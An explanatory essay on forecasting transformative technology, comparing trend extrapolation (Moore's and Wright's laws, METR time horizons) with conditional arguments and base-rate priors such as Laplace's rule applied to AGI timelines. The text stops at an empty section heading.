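# Forecasting transformative technology: how much weight past trends deserve against conditional arguments

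## Two ways to argue about a technology that does not yet exist

Technology forecasting tries to predict whether a technology will arrive, when, and what it will change. Most forecasts concern modest things, such as the budget of a railway tunnel, and forecasters have plenty of earlier cases to go by. For the few technologies that would transform society, they have hardly any earlier cases and nothing yet to inspect. People who forecast these technologies argue in two ways. Some find a pattern in past events and project it forward. Others describe a mechanism and argue that it will transform society if certain conditions hold. Most of the recent writing of both kinds is about artificial intelligence (AI), but both ways of arguing are much older than computers.

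"Transformative" is the usual word for technologies on this scale, but people use it loosely. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) note in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* that business consultants and the White House had already described AI as transforming the economy by 2018. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI more strictly, as AI that brings about a transition comparable to or larger than the agricultural or industrial revolution. The same standard can be applied to the social effects of other technologies. The standard example outside AI is steam power, which with coal set off the industrial revolution.

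Electricity changed daily life almost everywhere, but it falls short of this bar. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone point out that neither electricity nor the internal combustion engine, taken alone, changed the nature of civilisation as farming did, or improved measures of human well-being as sharply as the industrial revolution did. They also quote the economic historian Joel Mokyr, who describes the industrial revolution as a phase transition in which "the old parameters no longer hold". If Mokyr is right, a transformative technology is the kind of event that changes the trends forecasters extrapolate.

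### Projecting a pattern and reasoning from an "if"

An inductive argument projects a pattern found in past cases onto a future case. For example, *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) reports that railways cost on average 44.7% more than forecast, and that the forecasts had not improved over the 70 years for which he had data. A planner who concludes from this that the next railway will probably overrun too is arguing inductively. She does not need a theory of why railways overrun, although Flyvbjerg attributes it to a mixture of optimism and deliberate understatement.

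The best-known inductive argument about AI starts from Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The inventor Ray Kurzweil noticed similar growth in disk sizes, network capacity and pixels per dollar, grouped AI with these technologies, and concluded that it would also grow exponentially. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) discusses this argument and calls Moore's law a "non-causal model", meaning that one can extend the trend without understanding what drives it.

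Logicians use "inductive" more broadly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Inductive Logic* explains that true premises guarantee the conclusion in a deductive argument and support it to some degree in an inductive one. Nearly every forecast is inductive in that sense, so the narrower sense, projection from past cases, is more useful for telling forecasts apart.

A conditional argument has the form "if these conditions hold, this mechanism will produce that result". The "if" part is the antecedent, and the mechanism is the parts and causal steps that would produce the result. In September 1933, according to a biography by OSTI, the US Department of Energy's scientific information office, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard realized that if some element released more than one neutron for each neutron it absorbed, a chain reaction might be possible, and with it an atomic bomb. In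 this mechanism, one neutron splits an atom and frees two, those two split two more atoms, and the number keeps doubling.

Szilard's conditional argument was correct in 1933, but for more than five years nobody could name an element that satisfied it. In his own recollection, reproduced by physics.info, he "didn't see at the moment" how to find one. A fellow scientist recalled in an interview for Web of Stories that Szilard suspected beryllium, tried it, and found that it did not work. In January 1939 Szilard heard about the fission of uranium, and on December 2, 1942, he and Enrico Fermi achieved the first controlled chain reaction.

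Armstrong and colleagues give an AI example of the same form: if an AI as capable as a person can be copied easily and costs little to run, mass unemployment among ordinary people will follow. The copies would compete with human workers, and an employer who can run a copy for less than a worker's wage has little reason to pay the wage. Someone can accept every step of this argument and still think no one will build such a machine this century.

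### Why a good conditional does not make its result likely

Philosophers use the terms "valid" and "sound" to describe what was missing in 1933. An argument is valid if its premises could not be true while its conclusion was false. It is sound if it is valid and its premises are true. *Validity and Soundness*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives a deliberately silly example of a valid argument: all toasters are made of gold, all things made of gold are time-travel devices, so all toasters are time-travel devices.

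Szilard's first attempt can be put the same way. If an element multiplies neutrons, it can sustain a chain reaction; beryllium multiplies neutrons; so beryllium can sustain a chain reaction. The argument is valid but unsound, because the second premise is false. That flaw did not count against the broader conclusion that a chain reaction was possible, which turned out to be true.

Forecasters rarely know whether a premise is true, so they have to work with probabilities. Write A for the antecedent and B for the result, and write P(B|A) for the probability of B given that A holds. B can come about in two ways, together with A or without it, and the two exclude each other, so their probabilities add up. The chance of getting A and B together is the chance of A times the chance of B given A, and the other case works likewise. This gives

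P(B) = P(A) × P(B|A) + P(not A) × P(B|not A).

Suppose, using invented figures, that a physicist in 1933 saw a 10% chance of anyone finding a suitable element within ten years. She put the chance of a chain reaction in that period at 80% if someone did, and at 1%, by some other route, if nobody did. Her overall probability of a chain reaction should then have been 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.089, or about 9%. Proof that the mechanism could not fail would have raised the 80% to 100%, but the total only to about 11%. News that doubled the chance of finding the element would have raised the total to about 17%. When the antecedent is doubtful and the mechanism is fairly solid, more work on the mechanism does little to change the forecast.

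The last term in the formula, which covers B happening without A, is easy to forget because the argument under discussion has no bearing on it. It hardly matters for chain reactions, but it might matter a great deal for mass unemployment, which a depression can cause without AI. If the 10% and the 80% stay the same and the chance of B without A is 30%, the total becomes 35%, of which 27 points have nothing to do with the mechanism. Showing that A is impossible would therefore not show that B is unlikely.

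### Where the numbers come from

The physicist's 10% could come from the record of past cases. A reference class is the set of past cases to which a new case is compared, and the base rate is how often the outcome occurred in that class. A doctor who asks how common a disease is among people like the patient is asking for a base rate. A base rate often serves as the prior, the probability someone gives to a claim before counting a particular piece of evidence.

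The likelihood ratio determines how far the evidence should move the prior. It is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the claim is true after seeing the evidence equal the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

Yudkowsky (2016), in *Introduction to Bayes' rule*, illustrates the rule with a medical test. One patient is sick for every four who are healthy, so the prior odds of sickness are 1 to 4. The test comes back positive for 90% of the sick and 30% of the healthy, a likelihood ratio of 3. A positive result therefore raises the odds to 3 to 4, or a probability of about 43%, so the patient is still more likely to be healthy than sick. If the disease were rarer, with prior odds of 1 to 99, the same result would leave the chance of sickness below 3%.

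Evidence that is equally likely whether a forecast is right or wrong has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's confidence in that forecast. For example, if companies announce promising prototypes whether or not the product is close, an announcement carries almost no information about how close it is.

The prior is the weak point in forecasting an unprecedented technology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that priors are often vague or indeterminate even in ordinary science, and here the reference class has only two members, the agricultural and industrial revolutions. The odds form of Bayes' rule helps somewhat because it separates the prior from the evidence. Two people with very different priors can still agree that a given result should triple the odds.

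### The curriculum team

*Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) describes a well-known case in which a base rate contradicted a team's own forecasts. In 1976 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman was working with a team on a high-school curriculum in judgment and decision making for Israel's Ministry of Education. After about a year, he asked everyone to write down how many months it would take to finish a draft of the textbook. Their estimates ranged from 18 to 30 months. He then asked one member, an expert in curriculum development, to recall how long other teams that had started from nothing had needed from the same stage. The expert said that about 40% had never finished, and that he could think of none that had taken less than seven years or more than ten. When asked how this team compared, he said it was slightly below average.

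The team carried on regardless and finished some eight years later. According to *Beware the 'inside view'*, Kahneman's later account, the ministry had lost interest by then and nobody ever used the textbook. The expert's own estimate had been as hopeful as the others, although he knew the figures from the other projects. He had not connected them with his forecast until Kahneman asked.

Kahneman and Amos Tversky called forecasting from the details of the case at hand the inside view, and forecasting from the outcomes of similar past cases the outside view. Kahneman recommends starting from the base rate and adjusting for what is special about the case. He also warns against making too much of his own anecdote, because the accuracy of the expert's figures was "surely a fluke" and the case for the outside view has to rest on more general grounds. Flyvbjerg reports a small piece of such evidence.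 New college students expected on average to do better than 84% of their peers, but the expected ratings were 20% lower in a second group whose members first had to report their own and their peers' entrance scores.

An inside view can rest on an inductive argument, so the outside and inside views don't correspond neatly to inductive and conditional arguments. In the curriculum story, by Kahneman's account, the team extrapolated from how long its first two chapters had taken, though these turned out to be the easy ones. That was an inductive argument, and it was also an inside view because the data came from the team's own project. The outside view in the story was inductive too, but it used the record of several whole projects. The story is good evidence for preferring the longer and more relevant record. It isn't evidence about whether records are a better basis for forecasts than mechanisms,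 because nobody in the room offered a mechanism.

A smaller example from the forum LessWrong shows the same distinction. Someone who completes 20% of a project a day might expect to finish in five days. But if she finished all her earlier projects just before the deadline, and this one is due in 30 days, she might instead expect to take 30 days. The first forecast takes the inside view and the second takes the outside view. Both are inductive, but they differ by a factor of six.

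The outside view in its original sense is always inductive, because it projects from a class of past outcomes. The inside view can be inductive, like the chapter count, or conditional, like Szilard's chain reaction. Usage has since become less consistent. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo listed what he had heard people call by each name, and trend extrapolation appeared on both lists. It counted as an outside view when someone simply extended a line, and as an inside view when they also gave a reason for choosing that line over another. Kokotajlo wants people to drop both terms and name the method they are using. He worries that the good reputation of reference classes has led people to trust looser habits, such as discounting a claim because it sounds strange.

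### The same methods on every side

Writers on different sides of the AI debate use both kinds of argument. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) divides writers on AI into those who expect it to transform society and those who doubt it, and describes trends and mechanisms in the arguments of both camps. Kurzweil, an optimist, cites exponential curves but also proposes a mechanism, in which each technology eventually levels off and the next one builds on it and advances faster. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who fears that superintelligent machines could threaten humanity, made a conditional argument in 2009 that includes trends among its conditions. He argued that a "posthuman" future would require current technological trends to continue and superintelligence to prove feasible.

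Sceptics also use both kinds of argument. John Searle's conditional objection, as Fisher and Severini present it, is that if intelligence depends on something peculiar to biology, no amount of engineering will put it in a machine. Theodore Modis argues from past trends. He has spent much of his career fitting S-curves, which rise steeply and then flatten, to many kinds of growth, and he thinks Kurzweil has mistaken the middle of an S-curve for an exponential.

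Shared data does not settle these disagreements either. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues found that people with similar training, working in the same organisations and looking at the same evidence, often reach very different conclusions about when advanced AI will arrive. Kurzweil and Modis are an extreme case. Much of the data in Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* came from Modis's research, and Kurzweil maintains that the two disagree only about how long the curves will take to level off.

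## Extending a measured trend

Kurzweil and Modis could forecast different futures from much the same data because many curves pass close to any set of past measurements, and the forecaster has to choose one. In trend extrapolation, a forecaster picks a quantity with a record, such as the price of solar panels, and a type of curve. She fits the curve to the past figures and reads off its value at a later date. The most thorough tests of the method use costs, because researchers can find them for many products and compare them across industries.

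### Improvement with time or with production

Moore's law began as an observation about transistors, but researchers also use the name for a general rule, that the cost of a technology falls by a constant percentage each year:

p(t) = p(0) × e^(−at)

Here p(t) is the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit in year t, and a is the rate of decline. In 1936 Theodore Wright proposed a different rule for aeroplanes. Under Wright's law, cost falls by a constant percentage every time cumulative production doubles, where cumulative production is the number of units anyone has ever made:

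p(x) = B × x^(−w)

In this formula, x is cumulative production, B is a constant, and w sets how steeply the cost falls. If w is 0.32, each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by about 20%. The usual explanation is that manufacturers learn by making things. A government that wants cheap solar panels can wait for them if Moore's law holds, but under Wright's law somebody has to build a lot of expensive panels first.

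Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested these two laws and four rivals on 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware, energy sources and beer, with records covering 10 to 39 years. They used hindcasting, which means they fitted each law only to data from before some past date and compared its forecasts with what happened next. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, and Moore's law was close behind. The errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws.

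The economist William Nordhaus had proposed one of the rival laws, which combined time with cumulative production. It fitted past costs well but forecast so badly that the team dropped it from the comparison. They recognised this as overfitting, in which a rule with more adjustable numbers fits chance patterns in past data that do not recur.

Sahal had already worked out why Moore's and Wright's laws perform so similarly. If cumulative production grows exponentially, as x(t) = x(0) × e^(gt), then the time elapsed is ln(x/x(0))/g. Putting this into Moore's formula gives a cost proportional to x^(−a/g), which is Wright's law with w equal to a/g. For example, if production doubles every three years and cost halves every nine, each doubling of production goes with a 21% fall in cost, and nobody can tell from those figures whether time or production lowered the cost. Nagy and colleagues found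 that cumulative production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) reports that when one law overshot, the other usually overshot by a similar amount, and that Wright's law was only slightly more accurate.

The two laws give different forecasts when production departs from its usual trend, for instance after a subsidy or a ban. A forecaster who uses Wright's law must also predict production. *From Sputnik to Starship*, a study of space launch costs, assumes that the mass sent to orbit will keep growing at 13.3% a year, its average from 2010 to 2025. On that assumption, the cost of launching a kilogram falls from about $3,800 today to $300 in 2040, but it would fall more slowly if the mass sent to orbit grew more slowly.

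It is also unclear whose production should count. *The structure of technological learning* examines how much manufacturers of machines that split water to make hydrogen learn from those making other variants or working in other regions. Several defensible answers lead to materially different cost forecasts, even with the same assumed learning rate.

### How quickly the error grows

A forecast that consists of a single figure is of limited use unless people know how far off it may be. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived the expected error for forecasts that use Moore's law. They work with y, the natural logarithm of cost, so that a constant percentage fall becomes a constant step down, and they treat y as a random walk with drift:

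y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Each year y changes by a constant amount μ, the drift, plus a random shock n. The drift is negative when costs are falling. The shocks average zero and have a standard deviation of K, the technology's volatility. Shocks in this model are permanent. If a silicon shortage makes solar panels more expensive this year, next year's price starts from the higher level. Someone who fits a straight line to the logarithms assumes instead that the price will return to the line.

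The forecaster does not know μ, so she estimates it with the average of the last m yearly changes and applies that average to each of the next τ years. Each future year also brings an independent shock with variance K², so over τ years the shocks add K²τ to the variance of her forecast error.

Her estimate of the drift will also be somewhat wrong, because the past changes contained shocks too. An average of m changes has a variance of K²/m. She applies the same mistaken drift τ times over, which multiplies the error by τ and its variance by τ², giving K²τ²/m. Past and future shocks are independent of each other, so the two contributions add:

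variance of the forecast error = K²(τ + τ²/m)

For solar panels, Farmer and Lafond estimated K at 0.15 from 33 yearly changes. For a forecast ten years ahead, the bracket is 10 + 100/33, or about 13, and the variance is 0.29. The standard deviation is 0.54 on the logarithmic scale, so a typical error is a factor of about 1.7 in either direction. With only five yearly changes, the bracket would be 30 and the typical error a factor of about 2.3.

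The two terms in the bracket are equal when the horizon is as long as the record. At longer horizons, most of the error comes from not knowing the drift. In a 20-year forecast based on five yearly changes, uncertainty about the drift accounts for 80% of the variance.

In practice she also has to estimate K from the same few years. If she measures her errors in units of the estimated K, the expected squared error rises by a further factor of (m−1)/(m−3), where m is the number of yearly changes. For five yearly changes, this factor is 2.

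Farmer and Lafond checked the formula against the costs of 53 technologies. Using six years of data at a time, they made 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. The squared errors grew with the horizon roughly as the formula predicts, but they were about twice as large as independent shocks would produce. The shocks tended to persist, so a year of unusually slow progress was often followed by another. With one extra parameter for this persistence, the model matched the errors well. The match is less impressive because Farmer and Lafond chose the parameter to produce it, although a single parameter could easily have failed to fit all 20 horizons.

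The forecasts showed no significant bias up to 11 years ahead. At longer horizons, where there was less data, progress was slightly slower than the trends implied. Forecasts also improved as they used more of the past record, up to the 16 yearly changes that the main test allowed. One would expect this if most of these technologies had kept to a fairly steady pace.

When shocks to a trend persist, large departures from it become more likely. Solar panels cost 82 cents a watt in 2013, and their price had fallen by about 10% a year since 1980. Farmer and Lafond expected the decline to continue at about that rate, but gave a 5% chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013. The formula for independent shocks would have put that chance at about 1%.

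The way they chose their sample favoured trend extrapolation. They started with 66 technologies and left out 13 whose costs had not fallen significantly over the full record. One of the 13 was nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. A forecaster in the early years of nuclear power could not have known to leave it out. The low error rates therefore apply to technologies already known to improve, and a forecaster who is unsure whether a new technology's costs will fall should expect larger errors.

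### Trends against experts

The most common alternative to fitting a trend is to ask specialists. Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021) note in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* that reviews often find such forecasts inaccurate and seriously overconfident, with the true value too often outside the experts' range. Farmer and Lafond cite the cost of American nuclear power, which forecasters underestimated by a factor of about three for several decades.

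Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, made the first systematic comparison of the two methods on energy costs. The expert elicitations asked specialists for a range of possible costs with probabilities, while the four statistical models used either Moore's or Wright's law. They tested forecasts for six technologies against the costs the industry had reached by 2019. The forecasts were made in various past years and looked no more than ten years ahead.

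The models did better than the experts. Their 5th to 95th percentile ranges contained the true cost much more often. Their medians were also closer to the true cost for five of the six technologies, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an account of the study by CMCC, a climate research centre that took part in it. But both methods were too pessimistic, with median forecasts above the actual 2019 costs in five of the six cases.

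Meng and colleagues did not conclude that models beat experts in general, and their sample of six technologies is small. All six are energy technologies, and the researchers think that government policies and market forces had sped up progress across the whole sector, so one common cause may explain most of the misses. Onshore wind shows how large such a change can be. Berkeley Lab's *Are We Underestimating the Potential for Wind Energy Cost Reductions* estimates that for five years the cost of onshore wind power fell two to four times as much per doubling as its long-term trend implied. The laboratory's expert panel, surveyed in 2015, did not predict this.

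Farmer and Lafond's long-range forecasts were slightly too optimistic, while the energy forecasts were too pessimistic. A forecaster therefore can't correct for these errors by always adjusting a trend in the same direction.

Experts can still help when a technology is too new to have a record. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which experts rate how complex a design is and how much each installation needs customising, without being asked about costs. The forecaster then uses learning rates from existing technologies with similar ratings. When its developers tested the method on solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the projected ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83% to 100%.

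### Exponential growth and the early part of an S-curve

Moore's and Wright's laws have no ceiling, but many kinds of growth level off. In the simplest S-curve, the logistic, the growth rate shrinks as the quantity x approaches its ceiling L:

growth rate = r × (1 − x/L)

At 1% of its ceiling, a quantity on an S-curve still grows at 99% of its original rate, so the curve is almost exactly exponential. Suppose the quantity starts there and at first doubles every year. After three years, an exponential would have reached 8% of the ceiling and the S-curve 7.5%, a gap that ordinary measurement error would hide. After seven years, the exponential would be at 128% of the ceiling and the S-curve at 56%. After ten years, the exponential would be at ten times the ceiling and the S-curve at 91% of it.

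Collecting more precise data in the first three years would help only a little, because a series contains almost no information about its ceiling until its growth starts to slow. *Modeling timelines for translational science in cancer* ran into this problem when it fitted S-curves to the number of publications on various medical technologies. It could not fit a logistic curve for three of the technologies, apparently because publication was still in its early, exponential phase.

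People have long extrapolated trends without accounting for limits to growth. Fisher and Severini recount that in 1904 the historian Henry Adams derived a "Law of Acceleration" for technology in general from the rate at which coal output was doubling. He later predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

Kurzweil's argument is harder to dismiss because it allows each technology to reach a ceiling while growth continues across a chain of successive technologies. He calls the exponential growth of the whole chain the Law of Accelerating Returns, traces it back to the Big Bang, and extends it to a merger of human and artificial intelligence in the mid-2040s. Data on the present technology's growth cannot confirm this, because the claim is about technologies whose growth has not started yet. Modis, by contrast, expects the whole chain to level off,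 as each technology does, so he has to estimate the height of a ceiling that nobody has reached.

Modis has tried this on an easier case, forecasting that internet use would level off near 72% of the population. That share can't exceed 100%, so some kind of S-curve was to be expected and only its ceiling was in doubt. The ceiling is still hard to estimate early on. When 20% of people are online, the percentage growth rate should have fallen by 28% from its original level if the ceiling is 72%, and by 21% if the ceiling is 95%. A couple of unusual years could easily hide that difference. Computing power per dollar has no obvious maximum, so Modis has less basis for estimating a ceiling and Kurzweil has less reason to rule one out.

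### Which years to fit

A forecaster who has settled on an exponential still has to decide which years to fit it to. That choice can matter a lot, as the best-known trend in AI shows. METR, a non-profit, times people on a set of software tasks and then gives the same tasks to AI models. It fits a curve relating each model's success rate to how long the tasks take people. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

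In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), published in January, Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the company Anthropic, had a time horizon of 320 minutes. METR also fitted exponentials to models released since different dates. Extending each fit by one year from Opus 4.5 gives very different results:

| Models in the fit | Doubling time | Time horizon one year later |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | about 19 hours |
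| Since 2023 | 131 days | about 37 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | a little over 90 hours |

The highest forecast is nearly five times the lowest, although all three use the same kind of curve and the same measurements. Farmer and Lafond's formula implies that the longest record should give the best estimate of the drift, provided that the drift has stayed the same. If progress sped up in 2024, including older models makes the estimate too slow. But a short record can easily mislead. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on LessWrong, reports that METR's first hint of a speed-up in 2024 was based on only six data points.

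To choose between the windows, a forecaster needs some idea of what changed in 2024 and whether the change will last. The LessWrong post suggests that the pace will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful attempts, takes up a sizable share of spending on computing. The forecast depends more on this argument about a mechanism than on the fitting.

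The first results of 2026 were closer to the trends fitted to shorter records. A forecaster who now works at METR had noted that the 2019–2025 trend implied a time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Within about a month, she felt that her forecasts for software were much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities again*). Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had a time horizon of about 12 hours, and by May METR had put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. The trend since 2019 would have reached 16 hours about ten months after Opus 4.5, and the trend since 2024 would have reached it in less than five.

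However, these measurements were very uncertain. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). METR can only set an upper limit on a model's ability if the model fails enough of the hard tasks, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest. Most of the original tasks had taken people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). METR considers any result above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. All three forecasts in the table are above 16 hours, so METR could not reliably tell which came true.

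METR has also revised its past estimates. When it changed its tasks and software in January 2026, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. These changes made the trend steeper, shortening the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. In March METR corrected its analysis again, which lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%. At a doubling time of 89 days, a 20% cut amounts to about a month of progress.

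### What the series measures

Critics of METR's graph object more to what its vertical axis measures than to how the trend was fitted. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, a response to alarm over the Mythos result, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that success half the time is a low bar and that the tasks cover only software. The choice of success rate can change how models rank. Claude Opus 4.5 set a record at 50%, with a horizon of around 4 hours 49 minutes. But in a statement reproduced in *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*, METR put its horizon at only 27 minutes for an 80% success rate, below the previous best of 32 minutes, set by the older GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

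Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, adds that the tasks are unlike real jobs because all of them can be scored automatically, none involves working with anyone else, and few penalize mistakes. He also considers METR's sample of human workers too small and too closely connected to METR. None of this would undermine the trend if AI improved at real work as fast as it does at the tasks, but there is some evidence that it has not. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found that the length of real research tasks AI completes inside OpenAI with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's graph had implied.

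In November 2026, after more than two months of access to Anthropic's internal data, METR reported that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the speed-up to the use of AI in the research itself, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR also warned that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any acceleration measured against it look larger. Outsiders cannot easily check these findings because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful.

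The choice of models also affects the result. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz observes that anyone who looks only at released models can still argue that the pace has not changed, apart from one jump at Mythos. The acceleration becomes clear once Anthropic's unreleased models are included. Naam's finding and METR's can both be right because they cover different companies and different kinds of work, with one covering messy research and the other tasks that are easy to check.

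Even a perfect record of time horizons would not by itself show when transformative AI will arrive. In *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?*, Karnofsky says that extending a long-running trend is one of the better ways to forecast something like world population, but that transformative AI has no comparable measure that experts agree on and that rises steadily. He proposes extrapolating underlying factors, such as the size and cost of AI models, and arguing separately that the transformation becomes likely once they reach a certain level.

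His analogy is a pan of water that has warmed from 70 to 150 degrees Fahrenheit. It shows no bubbles yet, but it will boil at 212. Predicting that requires knowing about water, because the thermometer readings so far don't show the boiling point. Someone with only the readings would miss the boiling and predict that the water will reach 250 degrees.

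## Base rates and the choice of comparison cases

When a technology has no agreed measure to extrapolate, a forecaster can count the years people have spent trying to build it. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out how to turn such a count into a probability. He imagined someone who knows only that the sun has risen every day so far, and asked how likely they should think it is to rise tomorrow. The same calculation works for an invention that people have tried and failed to build every year so far.

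### Laplace's rule of succession

Treat each year of work as a trial with the same chance of success, p. Nobody knows p, and Laplace represented this ignorance by taking every value from 0 to 1 to be equally likely at the start. For a given p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. Averaged over all values of p, it is

∫₀¹ (1 − p)^n dp = 1/(n + 1)

By the same formula, the chance of n + 1 failures in a row is 1/(n + 2). Dividing 1/(n + 2) by 1/(n + 1) gives the chance that a project with n failures behind it will fail again, which is (n + 1)/(n + 2). The remainder is the chance of success next year:

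P(success next year) = 1/(n + 2)

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) applied this rule to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human and for no more money. He counted from 1956, the usual date for the start of AI as a field. By 2020, 64 years had passed without AGI, so the rule gave a 1/66 chance of AGI in the next year and about a 20% chance by 2036.

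Davidson thinks 20% is too high because the rule starts with an absurdly high chance of success, 50% in the first year. Someone who used the rule in 1956 would have been 91% confident of AGI within ten years, although ambitious research projects rarely succeed that fast. The answer also depends on how long a trial lasts, which is an arbitrary choice. With two-year trials the 91% becomes 83%, and with one-month trials it becomes 99%.

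### A lower starting point

Laplace's assumption about p has the same effect as having seen one success and one failure before the work began. Davidson keeps the imaginary success and adds more imaginary failures. If f is the chance of success in the first year, he starts from one success in 1/f imaginary trials. After n real failures, that makes one success in 1/f + n trials, so the chance for the next year is

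1/(1/f + n)

Setting f to 1/2 gives Laplace's rule again.

Suppose f is 1/300 and there have been 70 failed years since 1956. The chance of success in the next year is 1/370. The chance of failing in each of the next ten years is 369/370 × 370/371 × … × 378/379. Each denominator cancels the next numerator, which leaves 369/379. The chance of success within ten years is 1 − 369/379, or about 2.6%. In general, after n failed years, the chance of success within the next k years is k/(1/f + n + k − 1).

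Few people have intuitions about a chance of 1 in 300, but the same assumption implies a 25% chance of success in the first century of work and an even chance within 299 years. A reader of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a visual guide to Davidson's report, objected that it makes no sense to speak of a "first trial" for AGI, let alone to give it a probability. The objection has less force if the forecaster starts with the 25% and calculates f from it. The length of a trial then doesn't matter much either, because shorter trials are each given a lower chance of success.

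The choice of f matters more than anything else in the calculation:

| First-year chance f | Chance in the first ten years of work | Chance in the next ten years, after 70 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 91% | 12% |
| 1/50 | 17% | 7.8% |
| 1/100 | 9.2% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 3.2% | 2.6% |
| 1/1000 | 1.0% | 0.9% |

Seventy years of failure drastically lower the forecast of someone who expected AGI quickly, but barely change it for someone who expected the work to take centuries. So that record is a poor reason to think AGI very unlikely. Even someone who started with a 50% chance for the first year would still be at 12%. Anyone who puts the chance below 1% must have believed, before counting any failures, that AGI would be extremely hard to build.

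Davidson also accounts for how firmly someone holds the initial estimate by replacing n with n/v, where v is the number of imaginary successes. With f at 1/100 and v at 1, fifty failures reduce the yearly chance to 1/150. With v at 0.1, they would reduce it to 1/600. He considers that far too big a change, because fifty failures are not very surprising when each year has a 1% chance. He prefers values of v between 0.5 and 1.

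### When to start counting, and what to count

The field of AI has a conventional start date, but a forecaster could count from other dates. Davidson considers 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable, and 1650, roughly when philosophers began trying to represent rational thought with symbols. With f at 1/300, starting in 2000 raises the ten-year figure from 2.6% to 3.0%, and starting in 1650 lowers it to 1.5%. With f at 1/50, the range is much wider, from 12% starting in 2000 to 2.3% starting in 1650.

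One could even argue that people have wanted to automate their work since 5000 BC. Counting every year since then equally would bring the chance close to zero, even though very little technological progress happened in a Bronze Age year. Davidson instead weighted each year by its progress, using French income per head as a guide, which made the years from 5000 BC to 1956 equivalent to only 139 modern ones. Adding those to the 70 failures gives a ten-year chance of about 1.9%.

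Years may be the wrong unit, since a year with a hundred thousand researchers should count for more than a year with a hundred. Davidson instead treats each 1% increase in total researcher-years as a trial. He estimated that AI research was growing by about 11% a year, compared with a long-run average of 4.3% for all American research. At those rates, a year of AI research contains about 2.5 times as many trials as a year in a typical field. The 70 years since 1956 then count as 174 typical years, the next ten count as 25, and the chance for the decade rises from 2.6% to about 5%.

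He also tried counting as a trial each 1% increase in the most computing power anyone had used to develop an AI system. Computing was getting cheaper while budgets rose, so a few years contained many trials. His central estimate for 2036 was 4% when he counted years, 8% for research effort, and 15% for computing power. The last figure depends heavily on guesses about future spending, and he considered budgets from $100 million to $100 billion for the largest project in 2036.

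In 2021 Davidson combined these results, gave some weight to the possibility that AGI can never be built, and arrived at a central estimate of 8% for AGI by 2036, with a range of 1% to 18%. The 8% would fall to 4.6%, he added, if there was still no AGI by 2025. He deliberately left out everything known about how AI systems work or what they can do. He describes the estimates as suitable for someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since received only yearly figures on the effort to build AGI and the news that it had not yet succeeded.

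They are priors, so a forecaster still has to add METR's time horizons and all other evidence about current systems. A chance of 2.6% equals odds of 10 to 369. If some finding is ten times more probable when AGI is less than ten years away than when it is further off, the odds become 100 to 369 and the chance rises to 21%. Someone with strong evidence about today's systems can therefore accept the prior and still reach a probability far from 2.6%.

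The method also treats the chance as constant from year to year, which is harder to excuse. AGI was surely less likely to arrive in 1957 than in 1970, because by 1957 there had been no time to complete the steps leading up to it. Davidson tested a version in which several independent problems must all be solved, keeping the chance for the first century at 25%. This moved probability from the early decades to later ones and raised his 2036 figure from 4.2% to between 5.4% and 6.9%. That change is modest compared with the effect of choosing a different f.

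### One case, many classes

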